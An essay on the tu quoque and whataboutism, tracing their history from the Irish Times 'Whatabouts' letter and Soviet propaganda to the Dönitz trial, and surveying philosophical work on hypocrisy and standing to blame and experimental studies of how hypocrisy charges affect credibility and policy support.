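# Tu quoque and whataboutism: answering criticism by pointing to hypocrisy

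## What are tu quoque and whataboutism, and where do they come from?

Tu quoque (Latin for "you too") and whataboutism are ways of answering criticism by pointing to a different wrong. In a tu quoque, the reply is that the critic does, or once did, the same thing. In whataboutism, the wrong may be the critic's or a third party's, and it need not closely resemble the original offence.

A woman who smokes advises her brother to give up cigarettes because they cause cancer, and he answers, "You smoke." His reply is true, but he leaves her to guess what conclusion he draws from it. He may mean that cigarettes can't be so dangerous if she keeps buying them, that he is entitled to keep smoking whatever the harm to him, or only that she is in no position to lecture. The vagueness helps him because he doesn't have to defend a conclusion he hasn't stated.

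The claim about danger fails once it is stated outright, because her habit doesn't change what tobacco does to his lungs. Textbook writers therefore class the tu quoque as a fallacy of relevance, an argument whose premises may be true but have no bearing on its conclusion. They treat it as a kind of ad hominem, a reply aimed at the person making a claim rather than at the claim. Matthews, in *Attacking authority*, finds this treatment understandable in a classroom, where students have just learned that a deductive argument succeeds or fails on the content of its premises, whoever states them. The complaint that she is in no position to lecture is harder to dismiss, because it is about her rather than tobacco. A critic's inconsistency also matters in some other cases.

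Whataboutism works by comparison. The philosopher Bowell (2023), in *Whataboutisms*, says its function is to redirect attention from the case in hand. In one of her examples, a government spokesperson defends a record on climate change by asking why nobody is scrutinising another country with far worse emissions. Nobody in that exchange needs to be a hypocrite. In another, a father tells his son Billy to tidy his room before football practice, and Billy protests that his brother Bobby, whose room is just as bad, has already gone out to a friend's. Billy is complaining of unequal treatment, not accusing his father of keeping an untidy room, so his reply is not a tu quoque. Bowell says his mistake is to infer from the unfairness that he needn't tidy his room. The room is a mess either way, though she allows that the unfairness might count if we knew more of the family history.

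People often combine tu quoque and whataboutism. Bowell's example of a Soviet-style answer to Western criticism on human rights cites slavery, lynching and American actions in Central America, as well as apartheid in South Africa. Against an American critic, most of that list is a tu quoque, but apartheid was another government's crime. People nearly always use the word "whataboutism" to criticize an opponent's reply, and some use it to dismiss a fair comparison.

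### Before the word

The practice is far older than either name. In chapter 8 of John's Gospel, accusers bring Jesus a woman caught in adultery and remind him that the law prescribes stoning. He replies that whichever of them is without sin should throw the first stone, and they leave. He challenges their right to carry out the punishment, but he does not deny what she did, and afterwards he tells her to sin no more. The Latin phrase was in use in English by 1614, when it appeared in the title of a comedy by John Cooke, *Greene's Tu Quoque, or The Cittie Gallant*.

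Aristotle distinguished a proof "relative to the person" from an absolute one. In 1690, the philosopher John Locke listed the arguments debaters use to win assent or silence opposition. One was to "press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". Locke called this argumentum ad hominem, and it involves no insult. For example, a debater who doesn't believe in divine commands can still argue from them with an opponent who does.

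In a passage from *Elements of Logic* that Matthews quotes, the nineteenth-century English logician Richard Whately set out the limits of the method. He held that the argument can establish that "this man is bound to admit it", given his principles or conduct, but not that "such and such is the fact". Whately accepted the narrower conclusion as long as the arguer was open about it. He considered it a fallacy to present a triumph over the opponent as proof of the proposition. By that standard, the brother has shown at most that his sister owes him an explanation for her smoking. He commits the fallacy only if he then treats the claim that smoking carries a risk of cancer as refuted.

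### How the word spread

The English word grew out of newspaper arguments about the Troubles, the conflict in Northern Ireland that began in the late 1960s. On 30 January 1974 The Irish Times printed a letter from a history teacher, Sean O'Conaill, about people he called "the Whatabouts". The lexicographer Ben Zimmer (2017) identified the letter in *whataboutery (1974), whataboutism (1993)*. O'Conaill wrote that the Whatabouts answered every condemnation of the Provisional IRA by arguing that the enemy was more immoral. They cited Bloody Sunday and internment, and after those the 1691 Treaty of Limerick. Three days later John Healy, a columnist in the same paper, called the habit "Whataboutery". *In a Word . . . Whataboutism*, published in The Irish Times decades later, also traces the word to the paper.

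The word "whataboutism" followed in 1978. According to Word Histories' *the emergence of the political term ‘whataboutism’ in 1978* (2018), its first known user, and perhaps its coiner, was Lionel Bloch, in a letter to The Guardian. The same year, Michael Barnard, a columnist at The Age in Melbourne, used it about the Soviet Union in a passage quoted by Zimmer (2018) in *New to me*. He complained of a rule of debate that nobody could attack the Kremlin's abuses without also "tossing a few bricks at South Africa".

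Soviet officials had been practising whataboutism for decades by then. When Americans reproached them over human rights, they brought up lynching and racial discrimination in the United States, so regularly that "and you are lynching Negroes" became a Russian catchphrase for this kind of reply. The reply had force because the lynchings were real, but they had no bearing on whether the Soviet state was imprisoning dissidents. American officials still took such comparisons seriously. In 1985 the Reagan administration paid for a conference in Washington to rebut the comparison between the American invasion of Grenada in 1983 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

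Edward Lucas, a British journalist, did the most to popularise the word "whataboutism". He used it in a diary about Russia in October 2007 and as the headline of an article in The Economist in January 2008. Lucas wrote that Soviet propagandists were trained in the tactic and that their Western counterparts had nicknamed it "whataboutism". If someone raised martial law in Poland or the jailing of dissidents, the propagandists would bring up apartheid, jailed trade unionists or the Contras, the American-backed rebels in Nicaragua. He recommended responding with Russian leaders' own words, which nobody could turn against the West, and said Western countries should criticise themselves more. Other English-language journalists adopted the word and its association with Moscow, and a few described whataboutism as a sort of Russian national tradition.

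That account is misleading as history. Russia and other governments were already making replies of this kind in official statements in the nineteenth century. Americans also make them, sometimes by criticising their own country. When The New York Times asked Donald Trump during the 2016 presidential campaign about the Turkish president's treatment of journalists and dissidents, he criticised the United States' record on civil liberties.

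Whataboutism also occurs in purely domestic politics. In October 2025 Politico published racist and antisemitic messages from a private chat among leaders of Young Republican groups. The US vice-president, JD Vance, responded by posting texts in which Jay Jones, the Democratic candidate for attorney general of Virginia, had imagined the shooting of a Republican politician. Vance said these were far worse. Aaron Blake of CNN wrote that Vance "epitomizes the GOP's move from morals to whataboutism" (the GOP is the Republican Party). OWAD's *whataboutism*, a vocabulary page, quotes that line to illustrate the word. Jones's texts were genuine, and voters in Virginia had good reason to weigh them, but they had no bearing on how bad the Young Republicans' messages were.

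### The Ryanair flight and the Dönitz trial

On 23 May 2021 the Belarusian authorities forced a Ryanair airliner to land in Minsk, where police took a prominent dissident, Roman Protasevich, off the plane and arrested him. The United States and the European Union condemned the diversion and threatened sanctions. Russia's foreign ministry defended Belarus by recalling a 2013 incident, when a plane carrying Evo Morales, then president of Bolivia, landed in Vienna because the United States wrongly suspected that the intelligence leaker Edward Snowden was on board. The ministry complained that Western governments had "responded very differently" to such events in the past and said they should "refrain from double standards".

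Russia's ministry answered criticism of Belarus by accusing the critics of a wrong of their own, so this was a tu quoque made on an ally's behalf. How much it proves depends partly on how similar the two landings were. In both cases, a government wanted someone it believed was on the plane. But Belarus diverted a scheduled airliner carrying ordinary passengers and arrested the person it wanted, whereas Morales was travelling as a head of state and Snowden turned out not to be on board.

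Even if the two cases had matched perfectly, the ministry would have shown only that Western governments were applying a general principle selectively, using it against Belarus after ignoring it in a similar case of their own. It would not have shown that Belarus was entitled to divert the flight. If anything, the comparison counts against Belarus, because anyone who thinks the 2013 landing was an outrage has a reason to think the same of the 2021 landing.

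A defence lawyer who points to the accuser's hypocrisy has to say what he wants the court to infer from it, while a foreign ministry can leave its conclusion unstated. The trial of Grand Admiral Karl Dönitz at Nuremberg is therefore a useful example. Dönitz had commanded Germany's submarines and then its whole navy, and succeeded Hitler in the last days of the war. The prosecution accused him of, among other things, breaking the London Naval Protocol of 1936, which barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship until its passengers and crew were in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Dönitz's Standing Order 154, from early 1940, told his captains, "Do not pick up survivors and take them with you."

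His counsel, the German naval lawyer Otto Kranzbühler, asked leave to put written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the wartime commander of the US Pacific Fleet. Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT* records the argument that followed on 5 March 1946. Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe, for the British prosecution, objected that whether the United States had broken the laws of war was "quite irrelevant". Kranzbühler replied that he did not want to prove that it had. He argued that the Americans had acted strictly within the law, and that because their navy had understood the London rules in the same way as the German navy, the German conduct was lawful too.

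Francis Biddle, the American judge, was skeptical at first and asked how any navy's practice could show what a law meant. Kranzbühler answered that governments make international law by their acts as well as by their treaties. He added that the term "merchant vessels" was ambiguous, arguing that the agreement no longer covered ships under orders to resist. His argument was cleverer than an ordinary tu quoque, which would have been "you did it too, so you may not punish us". Kranzbühler offered the other side's conduct as evidence of what the rule was, and conduct can be relevant to that question.

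According to Harbin's *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"*, Biddle eventually insisted that the questions go to Nimitz. Nimitz's answers appear in the Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, which is based on the report of three American naval officers who attended the trial. Nimitz stated that in war zones the United States had announced, its submarines gave a merchant ship no warning before attacking, unless it was a hospital ship or had a guarantee of safe passage. As a general principle, they did not rescue enemy survivors if doing so would expose the submarine to undue hazard or keep it from its mission. The tribunal did not admit all evidence of similar action by Germany's enemies. It had ruled out such evidence when Dönitz wanted to show that British submarines, like his own, put to sea before the declaration of war.

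Nimitz's answers affected Dönitz's sentence but not the verdict. The tribunal found Dönitz guilty of breaching the law of submarine warfare, but Harbin reports that it did not count unrestricted submarine warfare when deciding his punishment, in part because of what Nimitz had said. It convicted him of crimes against peace and war crimes, acquitted him of conspiracy, and sentenced him to ten years in prison. Harbin, a US Navy lawyer, concludes more broadly that the breach had become "an unpunishable offense" and that the rule was unworkable. He may be right about how navies fight, but the judges kept both the rule and the finding that Dönitz had broken it.

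Later war crimes tribunals have refused to treat tu quoque as a defence. In 2000 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the argument that Croat attacks on Muslims in Bosnia's Lašva Valley, including the attack on the village of Ahmići, were somehow justifiable because Muslims were attacking Croats. In a judgment partly reprinted by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the tribunal called this argument "flawed in principle" because the duties are absolute and one side's crimes do not release the other. Appeal judges repeated the point in 2008 and 2009, in rulings collected in *Tu quoque*, a page in the case-law database of the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT. Lawyers still debate the question, and Theodor (2026) argues for accepting the defence in *The Sinking Ship*. The courts may still allow something like Kranzbühler's manoeuvre. In the 2019 appeal of the Bosnian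 Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the judges held that whether evidence of an adversary's crimes is admissible depends on why the defence offers it and whether it tends to refute the charges.

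## When does a critic's inconsistency matter?

When the brother answers "You smoke," whether he has a point depends on if he means that his sister's claim is false, that she doesn't believe it, or that nobody could follow her advice. In other disputes, people use this kind of reply to suggest that the critic is hiding her real reason, has left out a comparison that matters, or has no standing to blame anyone. The same inconsistency can be quite good support for one of these conclusions and useless for another.

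### Is the claim false, or the speaker insincere?

The brother could infer that smoking is safe from the fact that she smokes only with a premise such as "people never do what they know to be harmful", which is plainly untrue.

He may still learn something about his sister from her habit. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, reads many charges of hypocrisy as challenges to a speaker's authority. On this reading, a speaker who doesn't follow her own advice probably isn't sincere, and nobody should defer to an insincere authority. Conduct can be strong or weak evidence of insincerity, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how weak it can be.

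Suppose a patient thinks it 80% likely that his doctor believes her own warning against smoking, and then sees her smoking outside the clinic. How far he should lower that figure depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability that she smokes if she believes the warning, divided by the probability that she smokes if she doesn't. If those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3, the ratio is two-thirds. Multiplying his starting odds of 4 to 1 by two-thirds gives 8 to 3, a probability of about 73%. Counting doctors gives the same result. Among 100 such doctors, 16 of the 80 who believe the warning smoke, as do 6 of the 20 who don't, so 16 of the 22 smokers are sincere.

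The drop is small because smoking is addictive, and many people smoke even though they believe the warning. Conduct is stronger evidence of what someone believes when acting on the belief would be easy. If a colleague warns you against a restaurant's oysters and you then see him order a dozen, you might put the probability of his ordering them at 0.02 if he believes his warning and 0.4 if he doesn't. If you again started out 80% confident in his sincerity, your confidence should fall to about 17%.

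These figures measure sincerity, not the danger of cigarettes or oysters. A patient relying only on his doctor's word has slightly less reason to worry than before, but one who knows the research on lung cancer has no reason to change his view of tobacco.

Aikin's conditions for a fair charge of hypocrisy fit this reasoning, because each rules out a kind of case in which a sincere person could easily have behaved the same way. The circumstances have to be similar. A father who sends a small child to bed at 7:30 and stays up himself has no double standard, because adults need less sleep. The lapse has to be regular, so a moral vegetarian who once gave in to a plate of ribs is weak-willed but still sincere. It also has to be recent enough, since an atheist's childhood as an altar boy is little evidence of what he believes thirty years later.

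When a speaker gives reasons, listeners don't have to trust her as much, so her hypocrisy seems irrelevant. Aikin makes an exception for listeners who can't judge the reasons themselves. If the speaker's conduct suggests that she doesn't accept her own argument, they may fairly suspect that she has cherry-picked the evidence. That suspicion justifies getting a second opinion, but not believing the opposite of what she says.

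### Can anyone follow the advice?

The conservative writer Peter Schweizer, whom Aikin quotes, asked how liberal prescriptions could work for everybody else if they didn't work for the liberals who advocated them. He was using the advocates' conduct as evidence about their advice. If someone believes in a plan and has the means to carry it out but still doesn't, the plan may be impossible to follow, in which case nobody has a duty to follow it. Aikin accepts that this kind of argument can bear on the proposal itself. The argument is only as strong as the case against other explanations, such as laziness.

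Aikin also describes turning the charge around, which he calls "tu quoque judo". Al Gore, the former US vice-president, was accused of hypocrisy because he campaigned against carbon emissions but travelled by plane. Aikin argues that if Gore couldn't avoid flying even though he was motivated, had ample means and knew about the accusation, his criticism of how society and industry work looks more correct. He compares Gore to a passenger in a train robbery. The passengers could overpower the robber if they all rushed him, but anyone who tried it alone would get shot. A passenger who urges a joint attack but stays seated until the others move is not a hypocrite. Similarly, when a father who smokes warns his son that cigarettes are addictive, his own smoking is evidence that he is right.

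The smoking father is a more convincing example than Gore's flights. Addiction keeps people smoking after they have decided they shouldn't, so the father's habit is what we would expect if his warning is true. His habit also shows only that stopping is hard, and a son who has never started can follow the advice without much trouble. Gore's flights help his case only where he had no workable alternative. A defender who counts every flight as further proof of the problem is no longer treating Gore's conduct as evidence.

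### Is the stated reason the real one?

Barceló Aspeitia (2020), in *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency*, illustrates selective application with a scene from the American legal drama *The Good Wife*. A wedding planner, Ms Dahl, claims a right to turn away a gay couple on religious grounds. The lawyer Diane Lockhart gets her to agree that Jesus never condemned homosexuality but condemned divorce several times. Dahl then admits that in the past year she has planned two weddings in which at least one partner had been married before. She therefore applies her principle to gay couples but not to divorced ones.

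An influential theory of argument would rule out Lockhart's questions. *More about Fallacies as Derailments of Strategic Maneuvering* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2003) treats argument as a joint attempt to resolve a disagreement, in which both sides need to agree on what they will take for granted. Pointing out that an opponent contradicts herself is fair within "one and the same critical discussion", but doing so across different discussions is the tu quoque fallacy, because people may assume something for the sake of one argument and the opposite for another. Two exchanges count as one discussion only if they concern the same disagreement, follow the same rules and share their other starting assumptions, and if the person accused plays the same role in both. A newspaper article and a reader's letter answering it a week later can qualify. Dahl's earlier weddings don't, because she wasn't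 arguing with anybody when she planned them.

Barceló Aspeitia replies that a fact can be relevant before anyone has mentioned it. He also denies that inconsistency is Lockhart's real complaint. If Dahl promised to ask all future clients about previous marriages, she would be consistent, but Lockhart would still want to know why Dahl had objected to a gay couple and not to divorced clients. On his account, Lockhart is voicing a suspicion that prejudice rather than doctrine explains the refusal, and is pressing Dahl to justify the distinction or give it up. He considers this move legitimate if the suspicion is justified, which takes less evidence than a justified belief would. If the suspicion isn't justified, he calls the move a whataboutism.

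His test is better for a case like Dahl's. The rule about separate discussions protects people who adopt a premise for the sake of argument, such as a barrister who argued the other side last week. Dahl was reporting her own conscience, and how she acts on other occasions is good evidence of that. The suspicion could still be wrong, because she says she never asked her clients about earlier marriages, and ignorance would explain the pattern without any hostility to gay people. Exposing a bad motive also wouldn't settle whether the law should let wedding planners refuse, since somebody else could make the same argument sincerely.

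Some replies concern what the critic would do in a different position. Anderson, Aikin and colleagues (2011), in *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance*, consider the retort that opponents of capital punishment would change their minds if someone murdered their child. Perhaps they would, but grief makes people poor judges of a proportionate sentence, so the prediction doesn't count against their present view. A similar prediction does count against a football fan who denies that his team plays dirty but would see the fouls at once if he supported another team, because switching teams would remove a bias. Anderson and his colleagues therefore ask whether the change of circumstances would improve the critic's judgment or distort it.

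### Has the critic left out a comparison?

A "what about" question need not accuse anyone of hypocrisy. Casey and Aikin (2024), in *What About Whataboutism?*, distinguish a second-person form, which charges the other speaker with inconsistency, from a third-person form, which reminds an audience of considerations it may have overlooked. They start from the view that a reason for doing something is always a reason for doing it rather than something else. For example, carrying Tiny Tim out of a burning building seems less praiseworthy once we learn that Tiny Tom was right beside him and the rescuer could just as easily have carried both, so "What about Tiny Tom?" is a good question.

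In Casey and Aikin's example of the second-person form, one speaker objects to a foreign country's treatment of LGBTQ people, and the other answers by bringing up state-sanctioned killings of leaders around the world. The second speaker assumes that the task is to decide who deserves the most blame. Casey and Aikin point out that moral judgment doesn't always require ranking wrongs, and that nobody could rank them without first looking at each one on its own.

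Their example of the third-person form is a couple discussing a dishwasher. Tamir wants to buy one, and Ronda asks about the price, the heat in the apartment and the difficulty of installing it, all of which matter. Then she asks about the noise, the water, the electricity bill, the residue on the glasses, the breakdowns and the lost pleasure of drying the dishes together. By the end his proposal feels weaker, though neither of them has weighed any of these drawbacks. Anyone can produce a list like this against a good proposal as easily as against a bad one, so its length is no evidence of whether the proposal is good. One drawback might be large enough to change the decision, or several small ones might add up, but the couple would have to estimate the size of each to find out.

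Casey and Aikin treat whataboutism as a distinct kind of argument, one about whether an earlier argument considered all the evidence. Bowell thinks the term covers several more familiar mistakes, such as changing the subject or dismissing a problem because a worse one exists. For example, when President Trump proposed banning certain vape flavours, a radio listener texted in to ask about guns. If the listener meant that vaping should wait until Congress had dealt with guns, that was a false choice, because a government can legislate on both.

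Bowell also gives more weight to fairness. In one of her examples, a manager asks Taylor to work a weekend but excuses Rowan, who has a hockey final. "What about Rowan?" may then be a good reason for Taylor to refuse, unless, for example, Rowan gave up an earlier weekend. Because the manager is openly favouring Rowan, Taylor doesn't need to suspect a hidden motive, as Lockhart did, to demand a justification for the difference.

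She also defends an essay by Jay Marlowe, who asked why New Zealand had welcomed Ukrainians and not others fleeing violence. The comparison is fair because the cases are similar, and Marlowe argues that racial bias explains the difference in treatment. But the comparison alone doesn't show which treatment should change, since New Zealand could also become consistent by turning the Ukrainians away. Marlowe needs a further premise, and he has one in the obligations to refugees that New Zealand had already accepted.

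### Does the critic have standing to blame?

Standing to blame is the entitlement to blame someone and expect an answer, which is different from being right that they did wrong. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine proposes reading whataboutism mainly as a challenge to standing. A person may deserve blame, but a critic who has done the same thing may be the wrong person to deliver it.

On 1 May 2003 Zvi Shtauber, the Israeli ambassador to Britain, said on BBC Radio 4 that whatever the Palestinians' grievances, "nothing can justify the deliberate targeting of innocent civilians". *Casting the First Stone* (2006), by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, starts from this remark. Cohen left aside whether terrorism could ever be justified and asked whether Israel's spokesman was in a position to condemn it. He distinguished two challenges to such a critic. "You too" means that the critic has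 done something similar or worse. "You are involved in it yourself" means that the critic shares responsibility for the act he condemns, and Cohen argued that Israel did so by denying Palestinians effective peaceful means of redress. The second challenge can apply even if the critic has done nothing similar. For example, a man who has never stolen anything can hardly reproach a boy for theft if he sent the boy out to steal.

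Neither charge makes an attack on civilians permissible, and a bystander to whom neither applies could condemn it in the same words as the ambassador. A later article, also called *Casting the first stone*, applies the test to Cohen and argues that he had no standing to condemn Israel because his condemnation was ungrounded and motivated by anger. But if anger were enough to disqualify a critic, people would rarely have to answer criticism. A theory of standing therefore has to explain why hypocrisy, unlike anger, would take away a critic's standing.

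R. Jay Wallace (2010) traced the problem with hypocritical blame to the equal standing of persons. Everyone has an interest in being protected from moral criticism, and when we blame someone, we treat him as having given up that protection by doing wrong. A hypocrite who has done the same thing keeps the protection for himself, and so treats other people's interests as less important than his own. Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, agree that equality is at issue but object that this explanation doesn't cover private blame, which the other person may never notice.

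On one view, a critic is a hypocrite if he is disposed to blame others for a fault but not himself, and has no good reason for the difference. Jeff and Kate, for example, both cheat on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and Jeff blames Kate for it. The charge of hypocrisy would lose its force if he blamed himself just as readily. Nina, who keeps lying out of weakness and feels awful every time, can therefore blame another liar without hypocrisy. A recent or frequent fault is evidence of the hypocrite's disposition but doesn't prove it. Jeff can regain his standing to blame others by coming to judge himself as he judges them.

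Fritz and Miller then argue that hypocrites forfeit the right to blame. People have that right because they are equals, all subject to the same moral norms. By exempting himself from blame for cheating, Jeff implicitly rejects this equality with respect to cheating. Someone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right, unless it is inalienable. Fritz and Miller compare Jeff to a son who disowns his family and returns years later to demand his inheritance.

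Macalester Bell (2013), whom they quote, objected that blame can also be petty or arrogant, and that nobody thinks these faults remove a person's standing to blame. She added that we can learn from corrupt critics as well as pure ones. Fritz and Miller reply that an arrogant critic need not exempt himself, and that whether blame is useful is a separate question from whether the critic has a right to it. Both replies are fair, but their comparison with the son is weak. The son can leave his family, whereas Jeff remains one person among equals whatever he thinks. Even a bigot who denies human equality keeps his right to a fair trial. Fritz and Miller would presumably call that right inalienable, but they would then have to show that the right to blame isn't.

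The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whose book on the subject is *The Beam and the Mote* (2023), raises a further difficulty for the appeal to equality. Someone who blames herself harshly for faults that she excuses in everyone else also treats people unequally, yet it would be odd to say that she has lost the right to blame. Fritz and Miller accept a similar consequence in the case of Olivia, who blames herself and everyone else for lying except Paige, with whom she is infatuated. They hold that Olivia has no standing to blame any liar. That is a lot to accept, but *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends the equality account against three recent challenges.

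Philosophers tend to think of criticism as a punishment or a lesson, and much of this debate relies on that view. Daniela Dover questions it in *The Walk and the Talk* (2019). If criticism can also be a conversation in which two people try to work out how to act, a critic who shares the fault may have much to contribute.

Schaefer and Jeffers (2025), in *The function of hypocrisy norms*, ask instead how condemning hypocrites benefits a society. They imagine a vegan organisation that wants to hire a committed vegan for a comfortable job. If there is no penalty for lying, meat-eaters will call themselves vegans too, and the employer will learn nothing from the claim. Now suppose people censure anyone caught preaching what they don't practise. If the job is worth 1 to an applicant and the expected penalty for a false claim is greater than 1, lying is not worthwhile, and the employer can trust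 applicants who say they are vegans. If the expected penalty is below 1, some will still lie.

The model helps explain why people who see nothing wrong with eating meat still condemn a meat-eater who preaches veganism. It also implies that they have little reason to punish someone who admits her lapses, since she isn't misleading anyone. Piovarchy likewise treats hypocritical blame as a kind of dishonest signal, without relying on the disputed idea of standing. In an article from the University at Buffalo (2025), Schaefer says knowing what the norm is for helps people judge when someone is misusing it for political purposes. The model shows what the norm could do but doesn't show that it arose for that reason. Even if it did, penalizing false signals wouldn't justify ignoring whatever else a hypocrite says.

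### Blaming and warning

When Jeff, who cheats on exams, reproaches Kate for cheating, he expects her to answer to him, and she can reasonably tell him to answer for his own cheating first. But if he tells her that the examiners have started comparing answer sheets and are catching people who copy, she would be foolish to reply that he cheats too. He is giving her information, and he may know it because he cheats.

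Many remarks are both a reproach and a warning. "You shouldn't smoke, it will kill you" can be both. If the listener replies "You smoke", that may be a fair answer to the reproach, since the speaker may have lost the standing to blame him, but it doesn't make the warning any less true. He may still doubt the warning because he suspects that she doesn't believe it, but that doubt has nothing to do with her right to criticise him, and other evidence can settle it.

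## Do charges of hypocrisy change people's minds?

Researchers have studied how far ordinary listeners separate a critic's faults from the truth of what she says. They have looked at people's opinion of the critic, their belief in her claim and their support for the policy she recommends. Evidence of hypocrisy consistently lowers people's opinion of the critic. It can also reduce support for the policy, but usually by less. Few experiments have measured belief in the claim.

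### Why people dislike hypocrites

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jordan, Sommers and colleagues proposed that people resent hypocrites for sending a false signal. Someone who condemns cheating gives the impression that he doesn't cheat, and people think better of him for it.

In the first of their five studies, 619 participants read stories about doping on a track team, cheating in a take-home chemistry exam, a missed deadline and infidelity in a hiking club. Sometimes the character they rated condemned the misconduct, and sometimes somebody else did. Participants thought better of a character who condemned it, but only if the story didn't reveal how he himself behaved. They apparently took his condemnation as evidence of his own conduct. In the second study, condemning an act improved a character's reputation more than stating outright that he didn't do it.

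The third study was about illegal music downloads. Participants thought less of a downloader who condemned the practice than of one who falsely denied doing it. This may be because condemnation misleads people more convincingly than denial does. An objection to false statements alone would not explain the result, because the first downloader could condemn the practice without saying anything untrue about himself.

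The fourth study tested "honest hypocrites", who condemn something and admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. In the last study, hypocrites who confessed to an unrelated but equally serious fault were not treated as leniently, so participants weren't just rewarding candour. These results fit Schaefer and Jeffers's model, in which people have little reason to punish someone who admits their lapses.

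Being candid doesn't always help, though. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants in all. In the first, 1,021 people read an interview with an invented candidate for local office from their own party. He said either that it is never okay for a politician to lie or that it sometimes is. Participants then learned that he had lied about the source of his campaign money. They considered the "never" candidate more hypocritical, but also more moral and more likely to be honest in future, and they were more willing to vote for him. Few of them probably shared his view, since only 8% of the 130 people the researchers asked in Chicago parks said that lying is never okay.

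These results are compatible with the false-signalling account. An honest hypocrite says that the act is wrong and that he does it anyway, whereas the flexible candidate says that it is sometimes fine, which suggests that he will do it again. Both teams found that people use moral statements to predict conduct. But the Chicago results limit the account. A signal should lose its value once people know it is false, yet participants who had just caught the candidate lying still took his "never" as a sign of future honesty.

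### How reasonable does "you too" sound?

People can dislike a hypocrite without accepting a reply that points out the hypocrisy. In *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998), the Dutch argumentation theorist Frans van Eemeren and his colleagues tested whether people without training in argument agree that a tu quoque is a fallacy. They had 92 Dutch secondary-school pupils read 48 short dialogues and rate the second speaker's answer from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one dialogue, a speaker advises their partner to eat less chocolate, and the partner tells the speaker to look at their own growing stomach.

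The pupils gave tu quoque replies an average of 4.45, slightly above the midpoint. Attacks on the speaker's motives got 3.9 and direct attacks on competence or character got 2.91, while replies that broke no rule got 5.29. Tu quoque replies averaged only 3.66 in scientific discussions, such as when a researcher accused of mishandling statistics answers that the critic's statistics are no better. *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002) gives similar averages, between 3.22 and 3.78, for five more Dutch studies. Two Spanish replications also found tu quoque the most acceptable kind of personal attack.

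Garssen concludes in *Seemingly Unreasonable Ad Hominem Fallacies and Legitimate Personal Attacks* that, across the wider project, people consistently judge clear violations of the rules to be unreasonable. They are less consistent about the tu quoque outside scientific discussions. The pupils' distinction is still sensible, because a quarrel about chocolate, unlike a dispute over data processing, is partly about who may lecture whom.

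A listener can call a reply unreasonable and still be swayed by it. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, therefore adapted the Dutch experiment to measure how much 140 participants changed their belief in a conclusion after an attack on the person who proposed it. They concluded that people are very sensitive to whether a personal attack is relevant evidence, and that a theory based on rules of discussion can't explain the results. This is some of the only direct evidence on how personal attacks affect belief in a claim. But neither team compared a tu quoque with no reply at all, so part of any effect could come from hearing any reply.

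### Climate researchers with large houses

*Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility*, a 2016 article by Attari, Krantz and Weber, reports two large online surveys about a researcher who advises people to save energy. Participants who were told that the researcher had a large carbon footprint found him or her much less credible and were less inclined to follow the advice.

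The same team then asked whether the damage extends to support for public policy. In Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, 3,646 Americans imagined attending a talk by a leading climate researcher who recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When someone in the audience asked how much energy he used at home, he described either a modest home with efficient appliances or a large one with a high energy bill.

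On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher's credibility averaged +0.51 when his home was modest and +0.07 when it was large. Support for his policy, on a five-point scale, was only about 0.2 points lower with the large home, and for renewable energy the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility therefore fell by 22% of its scale's range, and support by about 5%. This comparison is rough and probably overstates the loss of trust, because one of the six statements in the credibility scale was that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice. Anyone who had read about the large house would naturally disagree with that statement.

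Attari and colleagues also point to a strong association between credibility and support. Among people who found the researcher least credible, 26 of 34 opposed the carbon tax; among those who found him most credible, 69 of 81 supported it. But people who already dislike carbon taxes may distrust anyone who recommends one, so this association can't show how much support the researcher lost because of his energy bills. Randomly assigning the houses made it possible to estimate that loss, which was much smaller, at 0.2 points. The survey also asked whether climate change is happening, but the analysis used the answers to help explain credibility and policy support and didn't test whether the large house changed those answers.

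Newer work suggests that reactions to hypocrisy depend on the audience's politics. Niella, Navajas and Deroy (2025), in *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal*, ran two studies with 962 Americans. In one story, Sofia drove to work every day, and in one version of it she had also urged her coworkers to switch to cycling. Participants found the same conduct less acceptable in someone who had preached against it, but this penalty was smaller among strong supporters of climate policy. In the second study, which used social media posts about politicians, the penalty was also smaller when the politician was from the participant's own side.

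Participants in the second study also divided an imaginary $100 among an environmental charity, a group that denies climate change and a neutral charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice with real money. Reading about hypocrisy rather than plain environmental harm made no significant difference to what they gave. Donating isn't the same as supporting a politician's policy, but in this case people condemned the hypocrite without giving significantly less to the cause.

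People may also notice hypocrisy because they already want to reject the message. Pillow, Hale and colleagues (2023), in *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy*, found that participants saw more hypocrisy in people who had threatened their self-esteem, sense of belonging or similar needs, and were more likely to reject those people's advice. The data are correlational, so the rejection could have come first. If it did, some of the link between hypocrisy and lost persuasion outside the laboratory exists because people use hypocrisy to justify a rejection they have already made.

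### Whataboutism between governments

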